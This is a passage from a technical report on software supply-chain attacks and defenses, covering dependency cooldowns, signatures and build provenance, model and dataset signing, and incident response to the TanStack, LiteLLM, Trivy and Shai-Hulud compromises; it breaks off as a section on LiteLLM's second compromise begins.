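If all three are true, waiting avoids most attacks and has little downside. There is good evidence for the first in hijacks of popular packages, but poor evidence in other attacks. The second is partly true, and the third matters less if security fixes can be installed without waiting.

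### How many attacks a wait would have stopped

Woodruff found that eight of ten recent attacks had lasted less than a week, according to EarlyTerms' *Dependency Cooldowns*. Santos-Grueiro tested delayed installation on the 41 malicious releases from stolen-credential incidents by checking which would still have been online at a given age. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait 40.

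The only release that gets past a seven-day wait is the one with no known removal time, so it may not be a real failure of the wait. The longest known time online was 2.5 days, so a three-day wait would have done as well as a seven-day one.

Some of the most damaging attacks were even shorter. Datadog Security Labs' *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) calculates that a 12-hour wait would have been enough to avoid both the axios hijack and the nx attack of August 2025.

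Santos-Grueiro's wider count of npm advisories is less encouraging. It covers 4,229 malicious versions of existing packages, including many that never made the news.

| Time since publication | Malicious versions with an advisory |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 76% |
| 7 days | 83% |
| 30 days | 90% |
| 365 days | More than 99% |

About 700 of the versions had no advisory after a week. Advisories often come out after a version is removed, so many of the 700 may already have been offline, and these percentages probably understate the benefit of waiting. Most of the benefit comes on the first day, and extending the wait from a week to a month adds only seven percentage points.

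Semgrep's *Your Window of Exposure is the Attacker's Window of Opportunity* (2026) suggests waiting 24 to 48 hours before installing a new release, while Dark Reading's *A 2-Week Prescription for Eliminating Supply Chain Threats* reported earlier advice to wait two weeks. Tassio recommends eight days and expects "little to no negative impact on developers". Tassio used advisory dates, which would tend to favour a longer wait than removal times do.

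These cooldowns offer little protection against look-alike packages, which can stay on a registry for months. Cooldowns work best against attacks that can reach the most people in an hour.

### Who finds the malicious releases

Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that people who wait rely on others getting hacked first, which makes those others unpaid testers who never agreed to the job. If everybody waited, they would all install the release a few days later without anyone having discovered a problem.

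Users have found some attacks, including those on coa, event-stream and PyTorch. But in the axios hijack, Socket's scanner issued an alert before the malicious axios releases came out. A commenter in *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead*, a forum discussion from May 2026, points out that maintainers can also notice a release they did not make, regardless of who installs it.

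A simple model shows when the objection holds. Suppose 10,000 people are going to install a malicious release, either immediately or after a fixed wait. The payload harms all n people who install it immediately, and each of them has a chance q of noticing and reporting it before the wait ends. Scanners, researchers and the maintainer have a combined chance s of finding it without any users. The chance that nobody finds it in time is:

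(1 − s) × (1 − q)^n

If nobody does, everyone who waited becomes a victim too. The expected number of victims is therefore:

V = n + (10,000 − n) × (1 − s) × (1 − q)^n

The table assumes that one early user in 5,000 would report the problem.

| Share of users who wait | Victims if s = 0 | Victims if s = 50% | Victims if s = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Half | 6,800 | 5,900 | 5,200 |
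| 90% | 8,400 | 4,700 | 1,700 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |

If only users can discover the attack (s = 0), Paterson is right. When half of the users wait, each user who waits still has a 37% chance of installing the malicious release. When everyone waits, the chance is 100%, and the cooldown only postpones the attack.

If scanners and maintainers find 90% of attacks by themselves (s = 90%), every additional person who waits reduces the total number of victims. With these numbers, this is true whenever s is above 67%. Below that, having a few early users reduces the total, although the early users are among the victims. The difference can be small. At s = 50%, there are 4,700 victims when 90% of users wait and 5,000 when everyone does.

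The value of s is uncertain and varies between packages. In the tests described earlier, scanners caught from less than half to more than 90% of malicious releases. Popular packages also have maintainers and researchers watching them, so s is probably high for a clumsy hijack of axios and low for a carefully hidden backdoor. An alarm must also lead to removal, which took about three hours for axios, well within a one-day wait.

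Developers can also raise s deliberately. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025) suggests that maintainers of a few core packages could pin their dependencies to exact versions and review each update promptly, which would help everyone else detect attacks early.

Paterson would rather have the registry impose the wait. New releases would enter an upload queue, where scanners and volunteer testers could examine them before the public could install them. The registry would also notify all of a project's maintainers, so an attacker with a stolen token could not publish a release without their knowledge. Debian already does something similar by holding packages for two to ten days before they enter its "testing" distribution.

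A queue would be fairer than cooldowns, because nobody would become a tester by accident. It would also protect people who bypass their own settings. Paterson gives the example of litellm, a Python package that attackers hijacked in March 2026. A developer with a careful project configuration could still have installed the malicious version by running one command outside the project. But in the model, a queue is the same as everyone waiting, so its success would still depend on s. The volunteers would matter most if the scanners were poor.

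### Attackers who delay activation

As cooldowns spread, attackers have more reason to write payloads that stay inactive until the wait is over. Datadog Security Labs warn of this.

A dormant payload can get past sandboxes and early users, but a scanner that reads files without running them can still examine its code. The release also remains visible, so a maintainer whose account has been stolen can still see a version that nobody on the project created. Dormancy therefore helps a hijacker less than it helps a malicious maintainer, whose releases nobody else expects to approve.

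Attackers can also alter existing releases instead of publishing new ones. Schneider argues in *Dependency cooldowns* that waiting would probably have prevented harm from the axios and litellm hijacks, but treats the March 2026 compromise of Trivy, a security scanner, as a different kind of attack. The Trivy attackers overwrote existing versions. A rule that checks only a version's age may accept altered code because the version label is old.

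### Security fixes and broken builds

Semgrep acknowledges that waiting could delay a critical security patch. Nobody seems to have measured how many updates are that urgent, but the number matters less if the tool can identify them.

Dependabot delays routine version updates but still opens security updates immediately, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). GitHub's *Tame Dependabot* warns that this exemption works only if the project has switched security updates on. Security updates also depend on somebody disclosing the vulnerability, so if a maintainer fixes a flaw without announcing it, the fix waits like any other release.

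A commenter in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, a forum discussion of Woodruff's post, asked whether an attacker could bypass the wait by calling a malicious release a security fix. That label alone should not work with Dependabot, because a published vulnerability triggers its security updates. An attacker could still persuade a person to override the wait.

Cooldowns also cause more everyday problems. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* describes automated builds that failed because of caniuse-lite, an indirect dependency with a new version almost every day. In one case the version was less than five hours old. JFrog's *Recently published NPM packages may be blocked for 24 hours* explains that the rule also applies to packages a company uploads to its private store, so companies may have to wait for their own software.

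### Three hard cases

The backdoor in SolarWinds' Orion went undetected for about nine months, so a customer who waited 30 days would still have installed it. To avoid it entirely, the customer would have had to delay updates for about nine months, leaving every vulnerability SolarWinds fixed in that time unpatched. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* concedes that waiting does little against compromised build systems, dormant backdoors or maintainers who sabotage their own work. Waiting does help when somebody discovers a build compromise within hours, just as it would with a stolen account.

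The first backdoored release of XZ Utils was 33 days old when Andres Freund alerted Debian, and the second was 19 days old, so a two-week wait would have let in both. A commenter in the discussion of Woodruff's post argues that a cooldown did help, because Linux distributions such as Ubuntu take months to put new software into a finished version. That delay did protect most Linux users. But Freund found the backdoor only because it was already running on the machine he was testing, so everyone else depended on an early user.

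Suppose a project releases and announces a fix on Monday for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. A team with a seven-day Dependabot wait gets the proposed fix straight away if security updates are on, and the following Monday if they are off. Here the right decision is to override the wait for that one version. pnpm, an alternative to npm's installation program, can do this automatically. According to Kochan's *pnpm 11.0*, pnpm's command for repairing known vulnerabilities adds the fixed versions to a list of exceptions.

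Exceptions to the waiting period should be as narrow as possible. Some projects in the study by Tanaka and colleagues exempted entire packages, such as cryptographic libraries, to get fixes quickly, but a malicious release of those packages would also arrive without delay. Santos-Grueiro recommends exempting exact versions from another of pnpm's security rules, and the same advice makes sense here.

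### From an option to a default

Renovate, another update bot, introduced one of the first cooldowns in 2019 because npm lets authors withdraw a package within 72 hours of release, which could break the builds of anyone who had already adopted it. Security became the main reason for cooldowns in 2025. Dependabot added its cooldown setting in July, and pnpm and Yarn, another installation program for JavaScript, followed in September. The pnpm project said that registries usually remove malicious versions within an hour, though the median in Santos-Grueiro's incidents was 3.1 hours. By March 2026, most of the major packaging tools offered a cooldown, according to Willison (2026).

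Tanaka and colleagues studied how popular projects used Dependabot's cooldown setting before it became a default. Among the 10,000 most-starred repositories on GitHub, they found 1,462 active projects that used Dependabot. Between July 2025 and April 2026, 135 of them (9.2%) adopted a cooldown. The largest monthly increases came in March and April 2026, around the time of the axios hijack, though the study cannot show that the hijack caused them.

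Delays ranged from 2 to 42 days, and seven days was the most common, used in 64.3% of the settings that had a general delay. Few projects changed their settings later, and all six that lengthened the general delay went from three or four days to seven. These choices show what developers were comfortable with, but Tanaka and colleagues point out that they do not show that seven days is the best length.

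No project gave up cooldowns entirely. Three projects run by Homebrew, which makes an installation tool for Macs, removed theirs while investigating why Dependabot had stopped proposing updates, then restored the cooldowns.

Security was a reason for adding a cooldown in 83 of the 92 cases where the researchers could identify a motive. In 43 of those cases, developers added it because of a warning from a linter, a program that checks files for mistakes and risky settings.

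The adopters also had more contributors, with a median of 360 compared with 179 for the other projects, and were more likely to have published a security policy. This gives some support to Paterson's complaint about fairness, since the projects left to install new releases first tended to be smaller.

A default waiting period can reach projects whose developers would never have set one. Version 11 of pnpm, which reached its release candidate in April 2026 according to InfoQ's *pnpm 11 rc release* (2026), waits one day by default before installing a new release. Yarn (2026) announced the same default for new projects on 19 May, and Dependabot's three-day default followed on 14 July.

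pnpm's default is weaker than it sounds, because it is "loose". If a project accepts a range of versions, pnpm chooses the newest one that is at least a day old. If no acceptable version is old enough, it installs a newer one anyway. pnpm's release notes for version 11.1.3 add that it records the exception and displays a message. This avoids many broken builds, but it also lets in a look-alike that an attacker published an hour ago, since a new package has no older version to fall back on.

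A "strict" wait refuses any release that is too new, or asks the developer first if one is at the keyboard. Since version 11.1.3, pnpm has used strict mode when developers set the length of the wait themselves, even if they set it to the default of one day. The figure of 36 out of 41 applies only to strict waits. According to JFrog's list of default settings, npm's own program has no wait unless users set one.

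## What signatures and build records can and cannot show

A cooldown protects a user only if somebody finds the malicious release during the wait. Signatures and build records require no wait, because the user's computer can check them before installing the release. However, people often think a successful check proves more than it does.

A user might want to know four things about a file:

- Nobody has changed it since a known moment.
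- A particular person or organisation signed it.
- A particular build system produced it from particular source code.
- It will do no harm.

Existing tools can provide good evidence for everything on this list except safety.

### How each check works

A hash check, like the one that exposed the Codecov compromise, is only as reliable as the source of the expected hash. A traditional digital signature depends on a private key that the publisher has to keep secret for years, and users have to find out which public key is the right one. Sigstore, a public signing service, replaces the long-lived key with a temporary one. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) outlines the method, which works roughly like this:

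1. The signer proves its identity through a login provider. For an automated build on GitHub, the provider is GitHub, which confirms which workflow is running. (A workflow is a set of automated build steps.)
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties this identity to a new key and soon expires.
3. The signer's software signs the file with the new key, which it does not need to keep.
4. A public log called Rekor records the signature, so that anyone can look it up later.

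A certificate for a GitHub build records the repository, the workflow file and the branch or tag that identifies the version of the code. The signature log cannot prevent a bad signature, but a project can monitor the log for signatures it did not make.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for build records. An SLSA record, called provenance, lists the build system, the instructions and settings it ran with, and the hashes of the dependencies it used. A user can check the provenance to confirm that a package came from the project's own repository and usual build system. An impostor who builds a copy elsewhere cannot produce matching provenance.

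The build record does not cover how code got into the source. Version 1.0 of the SLSA standard left dealing with unauthorised source changes to a future version, according to SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*. Version 1.2 can record whether a change met the project's review rules, but a reviewer may still miss a well-disguised backdoor.

Users who rely on provenance have to trust the build system. A reproducible build lets other people check that system's work by building the same source on their own machines, which should produce a byte-for-byte identical file. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that over 96% of the packages in one Debian release pass this test. Many of the remaining differences come from details such as timestamps and folder names, which developers can standardise. A rebuild, like SolarWinds' own comparison of three builds, can expose code that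 an attacker inserted during the build.

| Check | What success shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file matches the expected hash. | The hash may belong to a malicious file. |
| Signature | The holder of a key signed the file. | An attacker may have the key, or the holder may have signed malicious code. |
| Sigstore certificate and log | A named identity signed the file at a recorded time. | An attacker may control that identity. |
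| SLSA provenance | A named build system produced the file from named source code. | An attacker's code may have run during the build. |
| Reproducible build | The source code produces exactly this file. | The source code may be malicious. |

### Missing provenance after a theft

SolarWinds' malicious updates carried a valid signature, but an attacker who has only stolen an npm token usually leaves more evidence. The attacker uploads the release directly instead of through the project's build system, so it normally has no provenance record. If earlier releases had one, the missing record is a warning sign.

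In November 2025 pnpm introduced an optional rule based on this idea. The rule ranks releases from a trusted publisher (a build system the project has registered with npm) highest, releases with provenance alone next, and releases with neither lowest. pnpm refuses any release that ranks below an earlier release of the same package. The axios releases of March 2026 would have failed this test, because the project had previously used a trusted publisher and the attacker did not.

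Santos-Grueiro applied the rule to the 41 malicious releases in the collection of stolen-credential incidents. The rule flagged 17, in five of the 12 incidents. The other 24 belonged to packages with no earlier provenance to lose, and 13 of those, including the ua-parser-js releases, came out before npm offered provenance. Registries had deleted the malicious releases, so Santos-Grueiro had to reconstruct their records and, in two of the five flagged incidents, inferred that provenance was missing.

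The rule would help less often across npm as a whole. Of 1,654 attacked packages in the advisory records, 289 (17.5%) had earlier provenance or a trusted publisher. This share is uncertain (95% interval 6.5% to 43.9%) because a few large campaigns account for many of the packages. The share should rise as more projects adopt provenance. About half of the popular npm packages in Santos-Grueiro's samples had provenance, compared with a quarter of randomly chosen ones.

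The rule also blocks legitimate releases. Santos-Grueiro tried to install the latest versions of the 1,000 most popular npm packages with the rule on, and 16 (1.6%) failed. Among recently updated packages, 7.6% failed. One release, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of the 16 failures among the popular packages. In 2023 semver's developers released version 7.5.2, with provenance, to fix a vulnerability. A maintainer then published the same fix for the older 6.x line by hand, without provenance, so pnpm blocks it as a "possible package takeover". At least 994 public GitHub repositories now exempt that version from the rule.

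Comparing each release only with others in its own line would allow semver 6.3.1, but also axios 0.30.4, one of the malicious axios releases. The attacker published it from the same account the maintainers had used for 0.30.3, and neither version had provenance, so the rule could not distinguish them.

Attackers can also adapt, and Santos-Grueiro judges that those behind 15 of the 17 flagged releases had enough access to add the missing evidence. pnpm is vulnerable to this because it checks whether provenance exists, but not whether it comes from the project's repository. Tools could instead require the same signing identity every time, but requiring an exact match raises alarms on 75.8% of packages with at least two releases signed through Sigstore. Most of these alarms occur because the certificate names a branch or tag, which often changes between releases. Ignoring the branch or tag reduces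 the share to 13.9%.

For now, the rule works best alongside a short cooldown. It flags all five malicious releases that a strict one-day cooldown would have let in, so the two together would have stopped all 41. A project can also configure npm to refuse uploads made with tokens. That setting would have blocked the 20 releases whose attackers had only a token, but none of the 21 published from a stolen account.

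### TanStack: malicious releases with valid provenance

An attacker who gets inside the project's own build system does not leave this gap. In the December 2024 attack on ultralytics, two malicious versions came through the project's own workflow, and the attacker uploaded two later ones with a token. The rule can flag only the two uploaded with the token.

TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications, suffered a larger attack of this kind on 11 May 2026. An attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, according to OSV's *Malware in @tanstack packages exfiltrates cloud credentials, GitHub tokens, and SSH keys* (2026). The payload stole secrets, copied itself into other packages that the victim maintained, and republished them. It spread to more than 170 packages.

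TanStack's *Postmortem* reconstructs the attack:

1. At about 10:49 the attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. An automated check built the proposed code without waiting for anyone to approve it.
2. The attacker's code altered files in a cache, which the project's build jobs shared to save time. By 11:31 the attacker had removed the code from the proposal and closed it, but the altered cache remained.
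3. At about 19:15 a maintainer accepted an unrelated change, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the cache and ran the attacker's code.
4. That code took over the workflow's temporary publishing identity and uploaded the malicious packages straight to npm.

The attacker did not steal an npm token or change the release workflow. The provenance correctly named TanStack's repository, its usual workflow and its main branch, so a user who checked all three would have found nothing wrong.

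Several reports said that the packages had provenance at SLSA's Build Level 3, but SLSA (2026) disputes this. npm's provenance meets Level 2, which requires a hosted build system and a signed record. Level 3 also requires the system to isolate builds from one another and keep its signing secrets out of their reach. A system that met those requirements would have stopped the altered cache from reaching the release workflow. SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but it concedes that the standard does not cover the unsafe automated check at the start of the attack.

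The attack did leave other signs. The payload broke TanStack's tests, so both release runs failed and skipped their normal publishing step, yet new packages appeared on npm. SLSA says an alert for packages published during failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes. TanStack had no such alert and learned of the attack from an outside researcher, 20 to 30 minutes after the first releases. TanStack admits it was lucky, because a more careful attacker would not have broken the tests.

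An independent rebuild could have exposed the tampering even if the attacker had made no mistake. A rebuild from TanStack's source on another system would not have loaded the altered cache, so the resulting packages would have lacked the payload of about 2.3 megabytes and would not have matched the published ones. However, few JavaScript users have access to such rebuilds, and somebody would have to run them before installation to protect users.

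TanStack is not the only case. In the advisory records, Santos-Grueiro found 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers had published through the projects' own trusted publishers. pnpm's rule flags none of them. TanStack complained in its postmortem that once a project sets up trusted publishing, nobody has to review each release. npm now offers staged publishing, in which a person approves a release with a second proof of identity. This could stop a hijacked workflow from publishing by itself, if the person notices something wrong.

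### Signing a model with many files

The same tools can protect models. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a standard format for model signatures. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains how the format handles a model made of many large files.

The signing program hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. The manifest can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets. The signature is in a separate file, so the publisher does not have to repackage the model. The publisher can sign with an existing key or through Sigstore.

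To check the model, a user's computer recalculates every hash, compares the results with the manifest and verifies the signature. If an attacker changes one number in one of a model's 30 weight files, that file's hash no longer matches and the check fails. The attacker could write a new manifest, but could not sign it as the original publisher. A single signature over the whole manifest also prevents an attacker from combining files from different versions, which would be possible if the publisher signed each file separately.

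The method detects changes that would be very hard to find by inspecting the weights. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from C2PA, a coalition that sets standards for recording the origin of digital content, gives the example of an attacker who hides a malicious payload in unimportant layers of a model. The model's accuracy may barely change, so ordinary testing could miss the alteration, but a hash check would catch it if it was made after signing.

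A few large publishers have adopted model signing. NVIDIA signs all the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue, using the OpenSSF format. IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore, but IBM's *Signature verification* still describes the feature as experimental. Google's security team and OpenSSF have worked with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. There seems to be no public count of signed models or of users who check the signatures.

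Automatic signing is easier for publishers, but it also means that anyone who steals a publisher's account could upload a tampered model and receive a valid signature for it. Users could then use the signature to detect changes made after signing, but not the original tampering.

### The copies people actually run

Many people who run models on their own computers use a quantized copy instead of the files that the developer signed. A quantized copy stores each weight less precisely so that the model needs less memory. Someone other than the developer often makes this copy. Quantization changes the weight files, so their hashes cannot match the developer's manifest even if nobody has tampered with them.

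The converter could sign the new copy, but the signature would show only who made it. To show that the copy is faithful to the original, somebody else has to repeat the conversion and get the same file, as with a reproducible build.

Liu and Tsai investigated whether outsiders could repeat the conversion of a model to GGUF, a common format for quantized models. In August 2026 they examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found model files in 198. None of the 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion, partly because the format has no field for the build environment, such as the compiler and its settings. Only 19 of the repositories' descriptions named the version of the conversion program.

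Liu and Tsai then tried to repeat the conversion for four of the repositories whose publishers had disclosed more. The published information was not enough to reproduce any of the copies in the most common 4-bit format they tested. After adding a missing compiler setting and, for some models, a list of how precisely to store each part, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, and five of eight on Arm processors. One compiler setting produced identical files on every system they tested and had almost no effect on quality. So faithful conversion can be checked, but publishers would have to record more about the process.

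Allowing small differences between copies of a model would make checking easier, but would also let attackers hide changes. In Liu and Tsai's tests, scattered changes affecting up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass as ordinary variation between computers. A targeted change could escape their statistical test altogether. They therefore recommend requiring an exact match.

### Datasets made of web addresses

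If a dataset consists of ordinary files, a publisher can list their hashes in a manifest, as with weights. But some large image datasets contain only captions and web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures from the original websites. A signature on the list shows that nobody has changed the addresses, but it does not cover the pictures. A website's owner, or somebody who buys its expired domain, can replace the pictures at any time.

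The people who compile the dataset can solve this by publishing a hash of each picture as they first saw it. Users then discard every download that does not match. Innocent changes will cause mismatches too, because resizing a picture or saving it in another format changes its hash.

Suppose a dataset is published as a list of a million picture addresses, with a hash for each picture. Since its publication, websites have resized 50,000 of the pictures and an attacker has replaced another 100. All 50,100, or about 5% of the dataset, will fail the hash check. The user cannot tell from the hashes which 100 are malicious, but can exclude them by discarding every picture that fails. The protection is lost if the user keeps the mismatched pictures to avoid losing data.

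### Which model tampering would show up at once

Checking hashes and signatures before loading a model or dataset could expose some kinds of tampering on the first day, but other kinds would pass every check.

| Tampering | Would a check reveal it? |
|---|---|
| An attacker changes weights, a tokenizer or a configuration file after signing. | Yes, because a hash no longer matches. |
| An attacker replaces the whole model and cannot sign as its publisher. | Yes, if the user insists on the publisher's signature. |
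| An attacker signs a look-alike model under a different name. | Only if the user notices that the signer is not the expected one. |
| Somebody alters a model while quantizing it. | Only if another person can repeat the conversion exactly. |
| Pictures change at the addresses listed in a dataset. | Only if the dataset includes a hash for each picture. |
| A publisher signs a model that already contains a backdoor. | No, because the signed files are the tampered ones. |

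Users also need to know in advance who should have signed the model. If they take the signer's name from the page that hosts the model, an attacker who controls that page can change the name along with the files. An organisation can avoid this by keeping its own list of approved publishers and their signing identities, and refusing models whose signatures do not match it.

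## Taking down a compromised release and cleaning up after it

Cooldowns, signatures and build records will not stop every malicious release. When one reaches users, the response has four parts. Containment means locking the attacker out and stopping the attack from spreading. Removal means taking the malicious release off the registry, and later off the machines that installed it. Notification means warning everyone who may have installed it. Recovery means returning to software and secrets that people can trust.

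No single organisation can do all of this.

| Step | Who can do it |
|---|---|
| Withdraw the release | The registry and sometimes the maintainer |
| Block the attacker's servers | Hosting companies and domain registrars for everybody; each organisation for its own network |
| Publish an advisory | The maintainer, the registry, a security company or a government agency |
| Find affected machines | The organisation that owns them |
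| Replace exposed secrets | Their owner, though the service that issued them can also cancel them |
| Rebuild affected machines | The organisation that owns them |
| Check what else the attacker published | The maintainer and the registry |

### Withdrawing LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use more than 100 language models through one interface, so a server running it may hold the keys to its owner's accounts with many AI companies. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, 13 minutes apart, according to SOCRadar. The payload collected passwords, keys and tokens and sent them to the attackers.

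PyPI first quarantined LiteLLM, which prevents new installations while administrators investigate. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), this happened 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. The first user report arrived after 79 minutes, and PyPI acted a little over an hour later. By then people had downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations were fetching whatever version was newest.

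Sources disagree about how long the packages were online. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts it at about 40 minutes. NHS Digital, which issued an alert about the attack, puts the quarantine at 13:38 UTC, almost three hours after the first upload. PyPI's figure is probably the most reliable, because PyPI carried out the quarantine. Anyone looking for infections should still search the longest plausible period. LiteLLM told users to check everything they had installed up to 16:00, by which time it had worked with PyPI to delete the packages (Dholakia and Jaff, *Security Townhall Updates*, 2026).

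Defenders can also cut the payload off from the attackers' servers. The LiteLLM payload sent data to a domain that looked like one of the project's own. An organisation could block that domain, then search its network records for earlier connections to it to find machines that had run the payload.

Blocking the attackers' server does not always stop the theft. Five days earlier, the same group had compromised Trivy, a security scanner maintained by Aqua Security. According to the company's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), if the payload could not reach its server, it tried to create a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and upload the stolen data there. Aqua Security told users to search their accounts for such a repository.

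A useful advisory names the affected versions and times, describes the traces the payload leaves and tells users what to do. It also helps to say who is unaffected. LiteLLM told people running its official container image that the attack had not affected them, because the image used exact versions of its dependencies. (A container image bundles a program with everything it needs to run.) When attackers published a malicious version of Mistral AI's Python package in May, LiteLLM's *Security Update* said that LiteLLM did not use the package, so its users did not have to investigate.

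### Finding affected machines and replacing secrets

Organisations can search three main records. Lock files show which versions a project was supposed to install. Build logs show which versions an automated build actually installed, and they may be the only evidence if the build ran on a temporary machine. Software inventories list the components in each finished product. All three need to cover indirect dependencies, because LiteLLM could be installed as a dependency of another AI tool.

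LiteLLM published scripts, written by a community member, that searched build logs for the malicious versions. By default, the scripts covered only jobs that started between 08:00 and 12:44 UTC, but by PyPI's timing the malicious versions remained available for almost half an hour after that. A user who changed only the date could have missed an infected build and concluded that their builds were safe.

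Once an organisation finds an affected machine, it should assume that the attacker has every secret the machine could reach. Datadog Security Labs advised treating any installation of the malicious LiteLLM versions as "a full-credential exposure event", even if the package was no longer installed. The organisation needs to replace those secrets from a clean computer, as was necessary after the ua-parser-js hijack.

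One of the malicious LiteLLM versions installed a file that ran every time Python started, whether or not the program used LiteLLM. After the Trivy attack, Field Effect recommended wiping and reinstalling any system that had run a compromised version.

Maintainers also have to check what else the attacker may have published. LiteLLM paused new releases for six days. It hashed earlier releases, searched them for known signs of the attack and compared their contents with the source code. It then listed 20 PyPI releases and 20 container images as clean.

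### What remains after takedown

Container images, like caches and mirrors, can keep a malicious release in use after its takedown. An image built while the release was online contains the malicious version until somebody rebuilds it, and every new machine started from that image will run the payload.

Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) shows that users can be exposed to a compromised release for more than three days. Docker, which runs the public container image service Docker Hub, warned anyone who had downloaded certain Trivy images between 18:24 UTC on 19 March and 01:36 UTC on 23 March. One of the affected labels was "latest", so people could receive a malicious image without asking for a particular version.

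Stolen secrets can last even longer, because they work until they expire or somebody revokes them, whether or not the malicious release is still online. Datadog Security Labs reports that in the nx attack of August 2025, the packages were online for about four hours, and it took another hour to revoke the attacker's access.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM and Telnyx

Many projects run Trivy in their build systems to scan for vulnerabilities. As Trend Micro points out, a scanner needs broad access, so a compromised one can read secrets without breaking into anything else.

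| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late February | An attacker exploits a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's build system and steals a privileged token. |
| 1 March | The Trivy team discloses the theft and replaces its secrets, but misses some. |
| 19 March | The attacker uses a secret that still works to publish malicious versions of Trivy. |
| 22 March | The attacker gets back in after the cleanup and publishes more malicious images. |
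| 24 March | Malicious versions of LiteLLM appear on PyPI. |
| 27 March | Malicious versions of Telnyx, a package for phone services, appear on PyPI. |

The cleanup on 1 March failed partly because the team did not revoke all the old secrets at the same time. According to Mondoo's vulnerability record, replacing them took a few days, during which the attacker could have used a still-valid token to steal the new secrets.

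It is safer to cancel all of a project's tokens before creating new ones than to replace them one at a time. Suppose a project has two tokens, A and B, and an attacker has stolen A, which can read the project's stored secrets. If the team replaces B with a new token, C, on Monday but doesn't cancel A until Wednesday, the attacker can use A on Tuesday to copy C, and will still have access after the team cancels A. Cancelling both tokens first stops the project's builds until the new tokens are in place, which is one reason teams are tempted to replace secrets gradually.

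Aqua Security says its team contained the 19 March attack at about 20:38 UTC, just under three hours after it began. But its list of affected periods shows that trivy-action, a ready-made build step that runs the scanner, was affected for nearly 12 hours, until 05:40 the next morning. The attacker had moved 76 of the 77 version labels for this build step to malicious code, so projects began running that code without having changed anything. The real scan then ran as usual, and users saw the results they expected.

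LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build system and believes the attack began there. PyPI traces both the LiteLLM and Telnyx hijacks to a token exposed through Trivy. Aqua Security published its guidance on 20 March, so LiteLLM had about four days to replace its publishing token, which would probably have prevented the hijack. A short-lived token would have expired before the hijack without anyone having to act. Both projects have since adopted trusted publishing, which uses such tokens.

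The response to Telnyx was more automated than the response to LiteLLM, but no faster. PyPI gives extra weight to reports from trusted researchers, and those reports triggered an automatic quarantine. The quarantine came 3 hours and 42 minutes after the upload and almost two hours after the first report.

Nobody has published a reliable count of the victims. *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-written summary on the OECD's AI incident monitor, gives figures of more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. The pipeline figure is more than three times PyPI's download count, so it may include systems that could have installed a malicious version but did not.

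### Shai-Hulud and keyv

The Trivy attackers used stolen secrets to move from one project to another. Shai-Hulud, a family of malware that first spread through npm in September 2025, automates this. It uses each victim's publishing token to add itself to that victim's packages, as in the TanStack attack.

Whether such malware keeps spreading depends on how many new packages each infected package leads to. As a rough model:

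R = m × v × k

Here m is the number of package maintainers who install an infected release before its removal, v is the share of them whose tokens the payload can use, and k is the number of packages each usable token can publish. The outbreak grows if R is above 1 and dies out if it stays below 1.

For example, if three maintainers install each infected release, half have usable tokens and each token covers four packages, then R is 3 × 0.5 × 4 = 6. Removing releases twice as fast might halve the number of maintainers who install each one, but R would still be 3 and the malware would keep spreading. If only 5% of maintainers had usable tokens, R would be 0.6 even without faster removal. Cancelling tokens, or requiring a person to approve each release, can therefore reduce the spread more than a quicker takedown.

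The malware also spreads faster than people can respond. Patch Day Alert's *What 14 days of TeamPCP told us about registry defense in 2026* (2026) reports that it spread through a maintainer's packages in less than ten minutes each. Its second major version reached 796 packages. On 9 December 2025 npm revoked all of its older long-lived tokens, which only the registry could do for everyone at once. GitHub explicitly linked this step to Shai-Hulud.

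A later variant, Mini Shai-Hulud, was behind the TanStack attack of May 2026 and an attack in April on packages from the software company SAP. In the SAP attack, it also changed settings files in the victims' code repositories so that opening an infected repository in certain programming tools ran the payload again. A developer who wiped a laptop could be reinfected by downloading and opening the same repository, so cleanup has to include repositories as well as machines and packages.

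On 4 August 2026 the malware appeared in keyv, a JavaScript library for storing data, and eight related packages. Aikido's *Keyv and friends compromised in npm supply chain attack* says the attacker had compromised the maintainer's GitHub account. Underhill (2026) reported the same day, in *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack*, that one compromised GitHub account had led to malware in hundreds of packages. If both describe the same attack, the smaller count probably covers only the packages where it began. Changing an npm password might not lock out an attacker who controls the GitHub account from which a project publishes.

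### LiteLLM's second compromise

LiteLLM rebuilt its release system after the March attack, but attackers published another malicious version on 21 October. The cause was again a secret that had remained valid after people knew it was exposed. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, reconstruct what happened:

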